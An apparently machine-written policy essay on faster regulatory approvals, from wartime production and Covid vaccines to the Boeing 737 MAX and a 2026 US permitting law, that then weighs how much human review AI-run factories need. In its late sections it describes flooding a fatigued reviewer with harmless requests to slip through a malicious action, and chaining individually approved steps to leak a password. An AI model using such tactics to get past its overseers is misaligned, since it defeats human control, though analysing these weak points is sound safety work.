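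The rapid expansion also harmed workers. Accidents at work killed roughly 18,000 Americans a year in 1942 and 1943. Part of that toll reflects the larger workforce, but the rate of disabling injuries in manufacturing also rose, from about 15 per million hours worked in 1940 to about 20 in 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. New workers, long shifts and crowded plants probably all contributed, and the figures do not show how many injuries a slower approval process would have prevented.

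### A car factory in Shanghai

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, which shows that very fast building is possible in peacetime. The Chinese government removed one approval in 2018, when it exempted electric cars from the rule that a Chinese partner must own at least half of any foreign carmaker's plant.

The city sped up other approvals. Tesla obtained the land in October 2018, three months after it signed its agreement with Shanghai. The city issued construction permits in stages so that early work could begin before officials had approved everything. Officials also combined several final checks into one joint inspection, which the first buildings passed in August 2019. The national industry ministry still had to approve the plant before Tesla could sell cars built there, and it did so that November.

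As in wartime America, approvals were only one reason for the speed of Tesla's Shanghai plant. State-owned banks lent Tesla money, and the company had already spent years learning to make the same car in California. Tesla's plant near Berlin took about two years from site clearance to the first deliveries in March 2022. It received its final environmental permit only that month, but provisional permits had let Tesla build before then. The pandemic and a less familiar production process probably also slowed the German plant, so the difference between the two plants doesn't show how much time permits added.

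### From bombers to robot factories

The wartime record makes a one-year doubling time for robots more believable, at least for a few years. Aircraft and ship production grew at similar rates without AI, while a large bureaucracy decided who could buy metal. That growth lasted only about four years, and its end is weak evidence of how long it could have continued. By 1943 American tank plants could make 7,705 tanks a month, but the Army needed fewer, so output peaked at about 4,000.

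Machine tools are the closest wartime equivalent of robots that build robots, since factories need them to make more machines. Production of machine tools doubled roughly every 13 months, but it started from a small base and the government carried much of the risk. Harrison (2026), in *What It Takes to Mobilize for War*, argues that even an ordinary mobilisation would be harder now, because industry has less idle capacity and depends more on global supply chains.

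AI could remove some of the old delays. It could redesign a part in minutes and add up every factory's metal needs far faster than the clerks of 1943, and robots would not need months of training. But faster arithmetic would not settle whether scarce steel should go to tanks or locomotives, because that is a choice between people's interests.

Faster growth would also spread mistakes further. If the number of robots doubles every year and a design flaw takes two years to show, four times as many robots will have the flaw by the time anyone notices.

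## What happened when regulators were told to go faster?

Wartime governments could override almost any approval, but in peacetime governments have more often kept the regulator and tried to make it faster. Some governments have run steps in parallel, set deadlines, exempted particular projects, let applicants approve their own work, or made it harder to sue. These changes differed widely in how much time they saved and in who bore the added risk.

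### Steps run side by side: the Covid-19 vaccines

Before 2020, the fastest vaccine ever developed, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine on 11 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. It authorised Moderna's a week later.

A vaccine maker normally finishes each stage before paying for the next. It tests for safety in a few dozen people, for dose in a few hundred and for protection in many thousands, and it sets up full-scale production only once success looks likely. Waiting saves money because most candidates fail. Under Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, the US government took on the financial risk of not waiting by paying companies to equip factories and make doses while the trials were still running.

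Suppose early production of a vaccine costs $1 billion and the vaccine has a 50% chance of failing. Starting early then wastes $500 million on average, which is a small cost if it shortens a pandemic by even a few weeks. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year of use, or about 1.2 million a month. The US government backed six vaccines, two of which never received US authorisation.

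The FDA kept the large trials. Pfizer's had about 44,000 participants, half of whom got a placebo. In October 2020 the agency told companies to follow at least half of their participants for two months after the last dose. The White House had resisted this rule because it would push any authorisation past the November election. The agency took about three weeks to decide on each of the first two vaccines, compared with the six to ten months it usually allows for a full licence.

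Those quick decisions saved months, but the overlapping stages and years of earlier research on related viruses probably saved much more. High infection rates also helped, because a vaccine trial can't finish until enough participants have fallen ill. Pfizer had counted 170 cases by mid-November.

Some harms appeared only after authorisation. In April 2021 regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after finding six cases of a rare clotting disorder among nearly seven million recipients. The rate turned out to be about three per million doses, and nine people had died by the following spring. A longer trial would have been unlikely to catch this, because at that rate a trial that vaccinates 22,000 people has only about a 7% chance of including even one case. Monitoring after authorisation was the only practical way to find the problem, and it was especially important because the PREP Act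 protected the manufacturers from most lawsuits.

The rush also caused a manufacturing failure. At a Baltimore plant run by Emergent BioSolutions, ingredients for AstraZeneca's vaccine contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's, ruining up to 15 million doses. The FDA had not yet cleared the plant, so none of those doses reached patients. Congressional investigators later found that nearly 400 million doses made there had gone to waste, a large loss of money and supply.

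Vaccine makers could produce doses before approval because stored doses harm nobody. A factory that is not yet running is similar in some ways, so inspectors could check its emissions controls or machine safety while builders worked on the rest. The same approach fails when construction itself does the damage, as when a company fills a wetland.

### Deadlines: how long the FDA has to judge a drug

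In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and spend the money on more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to decide 90% of ordinary applications within a year (later ten months) and 90% of urgent ones within six months. Drugs were not approved automatically if the agency missed a deadline, and reviewers could still reject them. The typical wait for approval of a new drug fell from about two years before the law to about one year by the late 1990s.

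Much of that gain may have come from the new staff rather than the deadlines, since extra reviewers shorten a queue even without them. In 2008, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs under the law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. As a worst case, they blamed the faster reviews for all the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, which came to about 56,000 years of life lost.

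The deadlines themselves look more troubling. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline, and that drugs approved in the last two months before one had more safety problems later. The odds that a company would withdraw such a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. The first estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs are ever withdrawn.

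FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that they could not reproduce the result from the agency's records. Carpenter's team corrected its data and argued that the main pattern held. In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues published a larger analysis, which again linked approvals just before the deadline to more withdrawals, warnings and safety alerts. They also found signs that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review, when reviewers and outside advisers settle what doctors need to know about the risks.

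The deadline effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Hard cases take longer, so a drug still under review near the deadline may be riskier anyway. But if difficulty alone explained the effect, drugs approved after a missed deadline would do at least as badly, since those reviews took longer still. The effect is compatible with Philipson's result, because a system can save many lives overall while making some individual decisions worse.

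Deadlines would become more dangerous if applications grew quickly. Suppose again that an office can properly review 100 cases a month but receives 160. If a law forces it to decide them all on time, the time available for each case falls by more than a third. If applications then double to 320 a month, each case gets less than a third of the original time. Applicants no longer wait, but the shortage of reviewers leads to worse decisions, which are harder to see than a backlog.

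Since 2012, the FDA has started the ten-month review clock for most new drugs only after a two-month check that the application is complete. This slows decisions slightly but gives reviewers more time to deliberate.

### Exemptions for a named purpose: Germany's gas terminals

Russia supplied about 55% of Germany's gas imports in 2021 and had cut off most of that supply by September 2022. Germany had no terminal of its own for importing liquefied natural gas by ship. In response, parliament passed a law that took effect on 1 June 2022 and applied only to a list of named sites. It did four main things:

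- It declared the terminals necessary, so permit offices did not have to consider whether Germany needed them.
- It let officials skip the environmental impact assessment for floating terminals if this would help to avert a gas shortage.
- It gave the public one week to read the application documents, instead of the usual month, and one more week to object.
- It sent lawsuits straight to the Federal Administrative Court, with no lower court first and no automatic pause in construction.

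The first terminal, at Wilhelmshaven on the North Sea, opened on 17 December 2022 after about 200 days of construction, while similar projects had normally taken years. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called the faster pace the new "German speed" and wanted to apply it to other infrastructure.

The exemption explains only part of the speed. Builders drove the first pile in early May, before the law existed. The energy company Uniper had already planned a terminal at Wilhelmshaven, but shelved it in 2020 because too few customers wanted to book space. The government then hired ships that could turn liquefied natural gas back into gas, which avoided building a large plant on land, and it paid much of the cost. As in wartime America, guaranteed money probably did at least as much as simpler permits to speed up the work.

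The environmental harm is disputed. The ship at Wilhelmshaven used chlorine made from seawater to keep mussels out of its pipes, then discharged the treated water. Environmental groups challenged the permit, while the operator said the discharges stayed within legal limits. No one appears to have documented severe damage, but because the assessment was skipped, there is less information about conditions before the terminal opened. A second ship there later used ultrasound instead of chlorine, an option that an ordinary review might have raised before the first ship arrived.

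The exemption also stayed in force after the worst of the emergency had passed. In July 2023, after a mild winter, parliament added a site on the holiday island of Rügen despite strong local opposition. German terminals supplied only about 7% of the country's gas imports that year, and the government's estimate of their cost had more than doubled during 2022, to about €6.5 billion. Spare capacity is insurance against a cold winter or a damaged pipeline, so low use doesn't prove that the terminals were a mistake. But the law had removed the step at which an official would normally have asked how much spare capacity was worth buying.

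### Approval delegated to the applicant: Boeing and the 737 MAX

For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let company engineers approve parts of aircraft designs. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and showed how this delegation can fail. The case is the closest precedent for letting people approve something when they have an interest in the outcome.

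The system that applied to the MAX worked like this:

1. The FAA authorised Boeing to run its own approval unit under an agreed set of procedures.
2. Boeing chose the unit's members from among its employees. Under an older system, the FAA had appointed individual engineers, who reported to it directly.
3. Boeing divided the work of showing that the aircraft met the rules into several dozen plans. The FAA decided which plans to review itself and which to leave to the unit.
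4. For the delegated plans, members of the unit checked their colleagues' work and approved it on the FAA's behalf.
5. The FAA supervised the unit, mostly by checking samples of its work, and issued the final certificate for the whole design.

Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45 staff. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

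The FAA had practical reasons to delegate certification work to manufacturers. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Company engineers also often know a new design better than any outsider. Nobody has measured how much time delegation saved on the 737 MAX.

#### How a dangerous change got through

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed signals from two kinds of sensor, and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees based on a single sensor, which measured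 the wing's angle to the oncoming air.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. Investigators for the House of Representatives found that several members of the approval unit knew about this test, but found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

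Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required that training. A senior Boeing pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know how powerful the system had become. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency.

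On both crashed aircraft, the single sensor failed and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came four months after the first. The fleet then stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months, which cost Boeing about $20 billion directly.

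#### Whether delegation was to blame

An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department after the crashes concluded in January 2020 that delegation was fundamentally sound. The safety record partly supports this, since American airlines flew aircraft approved under this system and had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. Even if the FAA had reviewed every document itself, it might have missed the danger of MCAS, because Boeing withheld some of the most important facts.

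Delegation made it easier to withhold information from the FAA, because the people best placed to notice a change worked for Boeing, which wanted the approval. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents from the company's approval unit saw a risk of undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The FAA had about one supervisor for every 33 members of the unit, so it depended on members to raise problems.

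The FAA delegated more work as the project went on and its confidence grew, while Boeing was making the system more powerful. A decision to delegate rests on what the regulator knows about the design at the time, so the regulator should reconsider it if the design changes enough, but the FAA did not do so here.

In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules. The FAA must now approve the people a company chooses for delegated work, and companies must tell the agency about safety-critical systems and the assumptions behind them. The FAA must also review new safety-critical features itself until it has checked those assumptions. From 2019 the FAA inspected each new MAX itself before delivery, and in September 2025 it began letting Boeing do this again on alternate weeks. The FAA can now compare Boeing's inspections with its own, which it could not do before the crashes.

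### Limits on lawsuits: the American law of December 2026

The newest attempt to speed up approvals is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026. It leaves the approving agency in place and mostly limits what opponents can do after the agency approves a project. Fossil fuel companies, renewable energy companies and many unions supported the law, while most Democrats in Congress opposed it, according to *Trump signs landmark energy permitting bill into law* (Geman, 2026).

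Press accounts disagree about some of the bill's terms. Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) gives the old deadline for lawsuits as five years. *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Bookbinder, 2026), a memo critical of the bill, correctly gives it as six years, the general limit for suing a federal agency. The table covers lawsuits that challenge a federal environmental review.

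| | Before | Under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue | Up to 6 years | 150 days |
| Who can sue | Anyone the decision harms, over any issue that someone raised in comments | Only people who raised the issue in comments and allege "direct harm" |
| First court | Usually a district court | The federal appeals court for the project's region |
| If the review was flawed | The court could cancel the approval or stop work | The court can only send the review back, and the project continues |

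Cancelling the approval used to be the "ordinary" remedy, according to Hite (2025) in *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, a guide for Congress. Under the new law, "the only remedy" is to return the matter to the agency "without vacatur" (cancelling the decision) "or issuance of an injunction", as quoted by Sankar (2026) in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*. Courts can still block projects that violate other laws.

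Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports that the rules on courts and remedies took effect immediately. The requirement to have commented applies only if the comment period falls after the signing, and agencies have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

The law also tightens agencies' deadlines and lets applicants enforce them in court. In the version that Bookbinder analysed in October, if an agency missed a deadline, its senior managers on the project had to spend at least half of each week fixing the failure, and its head could not travel more than 25 miles on official business until the project had its permits. Penalties like these would put more pressure on agencies than the FDA's deadlines did, and the research on drug approvals suggests that some agencies would respond with hasty reviews.

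#### How much time it might save

The environmental review law covers more than 100,000 federal actions a year but leads to only 100 to 150 lawsuits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025). Big energy projects are sued far more often. According to a study by the research group Resources for the Future, cited in Joule Post, opponents sued over nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects that had completed a full impact statement. Challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 months for the rest.

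If lawsuits caused that whole 15-month gap, and the new law removed all of it, the average saving would be about 5 months for a solar project of this kind and 7 or 8 for a wind project. The real saving is probably smaller, because opponents tend to sue over the most contentious projects, which might have been slow anyway, and the law shortens lawsuits without abolishing them. District court cases usually take at least a year, according to *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time?* (2026), and appeals can take two or more, so skipping the district court should save time.

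Joule Post also cites the Breakthrough Institute, which found that agencies won 71% of appeals over energy projects and that litigation delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average. That average covers the time from the publication of the review to the end of the appeal, and some developers could build during it. It is therefore a better measure of how long projects faced legal risk than of how long construction was stopped. Legal risk also matters, because a lender may refuse to fund a power station while a court could still cancel its permit.

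Supporters expect much more. The administration forecasts $1.5 trillion of new energy investment, and its economists think the law could raise annual growth by up to half a percentage point. At the upper end, the American economy would grow about a quarter faster than it does now, which seems a lot to expect from changes to federal permits alone. Jason Grumet, who leads a clean power trade group, said a major project could get its permits in two to three years instead of six to eight, Inquisitr reports. That may hold for the slowest projects, but *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Camacho, Glicksman, Andreen and colleagues, 2026), a letter from legal scholars who opposed the bill, notes that the median impact statement already took only 2.2 years in 2024.

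State and local approvals, which make up much of Micron's list, also remain largely in place.

#### What critics think it gives up

Sankar, who works for the environmental litigation group Earthjustice, argues that agencies will have little reason to review projects carefully if a bad review can't stop a project. Some of the law's supporters recognise this problem. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster permitting, called the bill the most ambitious effort of its kind in modern American history in *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026). Yet in *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*, which discusses an earlier bill with the same kind of limit, the institute accepted that this approach makes outcomes most predictable for developers, with the drawback of "reducing agency incentives for compliance".

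Bookbinder, though a fierce critic, thinks some of the changes matter less than they appear to. Opponents who have followed a review can easily decide within 150 days whether to sue. Courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits over a poor review, because the agency usually reached the same decision again after more work. If Bookbinder is right, the limits on lawsuits will save less time than supporters hope and remove less protection than many critics fear.

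Another part of the law, which largely prevents agencies from changing or withdrawing permits they have issued, may do more harm. Renewable energy companies wanted this protection because the Trump administration had obstructed wind and solar projects. But Sankar points out that it also protects permits based on flawed reviews. If a court orders an agency to redo its study and the agency finds a serious problem, in most cases it still could not change the permit.

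Combining faster review with permits that are hard to reopen weakens checks both before and after approval. Regulators were able to pause Johnson & Johnson's vaccine within weeks of the first reports of clots. An agency that finds a gas plant does more damage than expected has much less room to act if the permit is locked in, and faster building would make that limit more harmful.

Forecasts of the wider effects depend heavily on who carries out the law. Camacho and colleagues cite modelling in which households would save only $50 to $78 a year on electricity, and not until 2040. NRDC, an environmental group that opposed the bill, predicts in its *Q&A* (2026) that greenhouse gas emissions from power stations would rise if the administration kept blocking clean energy. R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026) takes the opposite view of the environmental effects, partly because many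 of the energy projects awaiting review are power lines and cleaner power sources. Data centres, which critics see as the main winners, must now pay for the extra power and grid equipment they need.

### Which shortcuts were cheap

| What changed | Time saved | Check that remained | Who bore the added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine trials and production overlapped | Probably years | Large trials, an FDA decision, later monitoring | Mostly taxpayers |
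| Drug reviews got deadlines and more staff | About a year per drug | Reviewers could still refuse | Patients |
| Germany exempted named gas terminals | Probably years, partly for other reasons | Other permits and one court | Marine life and taxpayers |
| Boeing staff approved Boeing designs | Unknown | FAA samples and final certificate | Passengers and crews |
| The 2026 law limited lawsuits | At most 5 to 8 months for a large solar or wind project | Agency review, with little power to change a permit later | Neighbours and wildlife |

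Overlapping the steps was the best trade-off. It saved the most time, and the people who wanted the vaccine quickly also paid for the failures. Hiring reviewers is almost as good, because it shortens the queue without asking anyone to review less carefully. Deadlines were probably worth it for drugs overall, but mainly because they came with money for staff and because reviewers could still refuse approval.

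The other changes passed more of the risk to people who had not agreed to it. A passenger on a 737 MAX could not know that Boeing employees had approved the software, or that the FAA had missed how much the software had changed. The German exemption is the easiest of these to defend, because it responded to a real emergency and applied to a short list of sites. It would have been better with an end date tied to the gas shortage.

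Companies could use the vaccine approach more widely for robot factories, building at their own risk while officials complete their review. Tesla did this near Berlin, where it had to promise to restore the site if it didn't get the final permit. Building this way would keep many approvals from delaying projects without weakening the reviews, provided that the damage from building was reversible and the company could afford to reverse it.

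However, building before approval makes refusal harder. An official who rejects a finished $10 billion factory, rather than an application to build one, has to face its workers, lenders and the local mayor as well as the company. Warp Speed largely avoided this problem by backing six vaccines at once, so the FDA could reject one without leaving the country without a vaccine. Officials in a town with only one factory waiting to open would not have that option.

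## Which decisions are worth a human's delay?

Waiting for a person's approval makes sense for some decisions and not for others. Reviewing a decision before it takes effect is worthwhile when:

*chance of catching an error* × *harm avoided* > *cost of the reviewer's time* + *cost of waiting*

The chance that a review catches an error is the chance that there is one, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer would notice it. The review prevents only the damage that nothing else would have stopped. If a sensor would shut down a faulty machine after a minute, a review beforehand prevents only that minute's damage. Waiting loses more output when the economy could otherwise grow faster.

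### A conveyor and some solvent tanks

Suppose an AI system runs a robot factory and proposes speeding up a conveyor. If the change is a mistake, the factory will spoil some goods before sensors detect the problem and the system slows the conveyor again. An engineer could check the change in half an hour but is busy, so the system would wait four hours for an answer. The faster conveyor would earn an extra $10 an hour.

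The factory also needs tanks of industrial solvent, and the company wants to put them above the groundwater a town drinks. A leak could make the water undrinkable for decades. A review would take three months, and each month of delay would cost the company $1 million.

| | Faster conveyor | Solvent tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that the reviewer notices it | 60% | 60% |
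| Harm if nobody notices | $2,000 | $1 billion |
| Average harm the review avoids | $60 | $6 million |
| Reviewer's time | $50 | $300,000 |
| Cost of waiting | $40 | $3 million |
| Does the review pay? | No | Yes |

The conveyor review costs more than it saves because of the queue. If the engineer were free at once, the half-hour check would cost $55 ($50 for the engineer's time and $5 for the wait) and save $60. With a four-hour wait, the factory does better to try the change and reverse it if it goes wrong.

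When delay is expensive, it is often better to speed up a review than to drop it. The tank review would still be worthwhile if it took five and a half months. But if faster growth raised the cost of delay to $3 million a month, the longest worthwhile wait would fall to just under two months. The three-month review would then cost more than it saved, while a one-month review that caught the same errors would still save more than it cost.

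Permanent damage also makes waiting more valuable in a way that the table leaves out. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that delaying an irreversible choice has extra value when better information may arrive in the meantime, because people can still act on it. A month of delay has this extra value if it is spent testing the rock under the tanks, but not if the application sits in a pile.

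The rule's weak point is that its probabilities are hard to estimate. If the chance of a serious flaw in the tanks were 0.3% instead of 1%, the three-month review would avoid only $1.8 million in expected harm, less than the review would cost. For a new kind of factory, nobody knows which figure is closer, so two sensible people could apply the same formula and reach opposite conclusions.

Some approvals are also mainly choices between people's interests rather than checks for errors, as when a town board weighs a factory's jobs against its noise. Residents may reasonably want people they elected to make that choice, even if an AI system would make it faster and just as well, and the rule doesn't account for that preference.

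### When unreviewed errors spread

The rule treats each decision separately, but an AI system can repeat one mistake many times. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes an AI purchasing agent that misreads a supplier's web page. A clerk who misread the page would place one bad order, but the agent places forty before anyone looks.

Their book, which came out in October, includes a small model of how much review such a system needs. It has four quantities:

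- *a* is the share of the system's actions that nobody reviews, between 0 and 1.
- *c* is the cost of reviewing one action, which can include the cost of waiting.
- *h* is the average harm from one unreviewed action, before errors spread.
- *b* measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions.

People review a share 1 − *a* of the actions, at an average cost of *c*(1 − *a*). Each of the others causes harm *h*, multiplied by 1 + *ba*, because an error does more damage when nobody is checking the actions around it. The total cost per action is therefore:

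*T* = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *ba*)

Raising *a* slightly saves review costs at rate *c* and adds harm at rate *h* + 2*bha*. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives:

*a* = (*c* − *h*) / (2*bh*)

The formula applies when *h* is less than *c* and the answer lies between 0 and 1. If *h* is at least as large as *c*, people should review everything. If *c* is more than *h*(1 + 2*b*), they should review nothing. If errors don't spread (*b* = 0), one of these extremes is always best, so the case for reviewing only some actions depends entirely on how errors multiply.

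With a review cost of *c* = 1, a harm of *h* = 0.3 and *b* = 1.5, the best unreviewed share is 0.7/0.9, or 78%, so people review about a fifth of the actions. Darapaneni and colleagues describe the harm in this example as a third of the review cost, but an exact third would give 67%. If the harm rises to 0.8, the best unreviewed share drops to 8%.

In the 78% example, the best mix is to review a fifth of the actions. This costs 0.728 per action, compared with 1 for reviewing everything and 0.75 for reviewing nothing. It saves only 3% over no review because all actions in the model are alike. A reviewer who could pick out the riskiest fifth would do much better.

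Darapaneni and colleagues call the model conceptual and say that nobody has estimated its parameters, so the percentages are not advice for a real factory. The model also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share *q*, a review avoids harm of *qh* instead of *h*, and the best unreviewed share becomes roughly (*c* − *qh*)/(2*bh*). With *q* at one half, the 78% rises to 94%, so how much review is worthwhile depends heavily on the share of errors reviewers catch.

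### What human reviewers catch

Reviewers often accept a machine's suggested answer too readily and miss its errors, a tendency known as *automation bias*. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, a task similar to their normal work, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82% to 46%. That group had only five radiologists, and because the rating scale has several steps, a wrong rating did not always mean a missed cancer.

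Rare errors are harder to notice than common ones. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. As an AI system improves, its reviewers see fewer mistakes and probably become worse at spotting the ones that remain.

Time pressure also weakens professional review. American patent examiners get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted, and the law professors Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman used this change to study what happens when experts have to work faster. According to the summary in *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on the limits of human review, promoted examiners searched less and granted more patents despite their greater experience, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. AI may add to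 this pressure. Naito reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

Even an alert, unbiased reviewer can stop checking. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model workers who weigh their own effort against their own rewards. Suppose an AI system makes a serious error once in 1,000 cases, and missing it costs the public $1 million and the reviewer a $1,000 bonus. On average, a perfect check is worth $1,000 to the public but only $1 to the reviewer. If it takes twenty minutes, a self-interested reviewer will skim. Huang and colleagues also find that small differences in workers' ability to spot errors can produce very different behaviour, so careful checking might disappear abruptly as AI improves.

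Imperfect reviewers also limit how good the final decisions can be. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calculates the smallest share of an AI system's outputs that people must review to reach a target:

*share* = (*target* − *AI accuracy*) / ((1 − *AI accuracy*) × *share of errors that reviewers fix*)

If reviewers fix 65% of the errors they are shown and the target is 80% accuracy, they have to review at least 85% of the outputs from an AI that is right 55% of the time, but only 31% from one that is right 75% of the time. The same reviewers could not raise an AI from 95% to 99%, because even reviewing every output would bring accuracy to only 98.25%. An office that needs 99% would have to improve the AI or the reviewers.

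### When more requests mean less safety

People who receive too many approval requests start approving them without looking, a habit known as *approval fatigue*. Hospitals have had this problem for years with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of those overrides were correct, because the alert did not matter for that patient. But a doctor who has rightly dismissed many alerts is likely to pay less attention to the next one.

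*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this effect for AI agents that write and run software. Turan collected 125 actions an agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, and deliberately included many hard cases. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and a simulated reviewer saw every action above a chosen score. In one version, the reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then fell by two percentage points with each further review, until the reviewer was catching only a fifth of the dangerous actions.

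| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, sending the reviewer every request lets more danger through than sending about two-thirds of them. The extra requests are mostly for low-risk actions, and they use up attention the reviewer needs for the dangerous ones.

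Turan says that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and that a study with real people would have to confirm it. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, while a real one can take a break. Adding reviewers would probably help more than finding the perfect share of decisions to send them. Doubling the reviewer's stamina from 25 to 50 cuts the danger at the safest setting from 42% to 22%, and splitting the work between two people should do at least as well.

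Attackers can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. If a person has to review 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless requests. If a person has to review 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless requests before the attack has any chance of working. A company could similarly try to get a bad permit approved by flooding the permit office with routine applications.

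Overloaded offices may not notice that anything is wrong, because they record only the errors they catch, as Naito points out. Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications, of which 100 contain a serious error, and its reviewers catch 80. The next year it receives 20,000, of which 200 contain one, but the rushed reviewers catch only 40% of them. The office again records 80 errors, although the number it missed has risen from 20 to 120.

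### Keeping the judgement without the wait

Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if the workload keeps growing. Naito calculates that when the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity keeps up with demand for 2.6 years. If the workload doubles every year, as it might in an industrial explosion, the same hiring is enough for one year. The number of separate human decisions would therefore have to grow more slowly than the number of factories.

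Approving a standard design once is probably the most effective way to reduce review time. Suppose a full review takes 2,000 hours, of which 1,900 concern the factory's design and 100 concern the site. Reviewing 1,000 identical factories separately would take two million hours. Reviewing the design once and each site separately would take about 102,000 hours, or 5% as much. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already certifies some reactor designs separately from their sites. It did this for the design used at the Vogtle plant, so other companies can use that design without another full review of it.

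A flaw in a standard design would appear in all 1,000 factories, so the design deserves a much more thorough review than a single factory would. There is plenty of time for this, since a design review ten times as long would raise the total to only about 119,000 hours. Regulators could also allow ten factories at first and approve the rest after those have run for a while, which would help reveal flaws that no reviewer could see on paper.

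People can also set limits within which an AI system may act freely. A system that runs a factory's wastewater plant might be allowed to adjust any valve while pollution stays below half the legal limit, but need an operator's approval above that level. The operator then makes a few decisions a month instead of thousands an hour.

Such limits have to cover combinations of actions. Turan gives the example of an AI agent that reads a password, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file. Each step might pass a check on its own. In a factory, twenty small increases in pressure could add up to one that no engineer would have approved. The limits also need a barrier that the system can't get around, such as a valve that physically cannot open past the limit, because a check can stop only the actions that pass through it.

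Sorting decisions by how easily people can undo them helps to direct the reviewers' attention.

| | People can undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **Small harm** | Changing a conveyor's speed: let AI act, then audit a sample | Felling a few ordinary trees: let AI act, with a limit on the total |
| **Large harm** | Raising a plant's power use on a strained grid: let AI act while an operator watches and can stop it | Storing solvent above drinking water: review first |

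Sorting the actions requires judgement. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Human reviewers might disagree less or more, but a company would have an obvious reason to prefer the pragmatic reviewer's labels. Regulators should therefore set the criteria for sorting, and treat doubtful cases as irreversible.

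Companies can sometimes change a design so that a mistake is easier to fix. For example, a second wall around the solvent tanks, with a leak sensor between the walls, lets workers repair a leak before it poisons the town's water supply. That may cost less than months of waiting for approval, and it protects the town even if the reviewer misses something.

### What a sample can find

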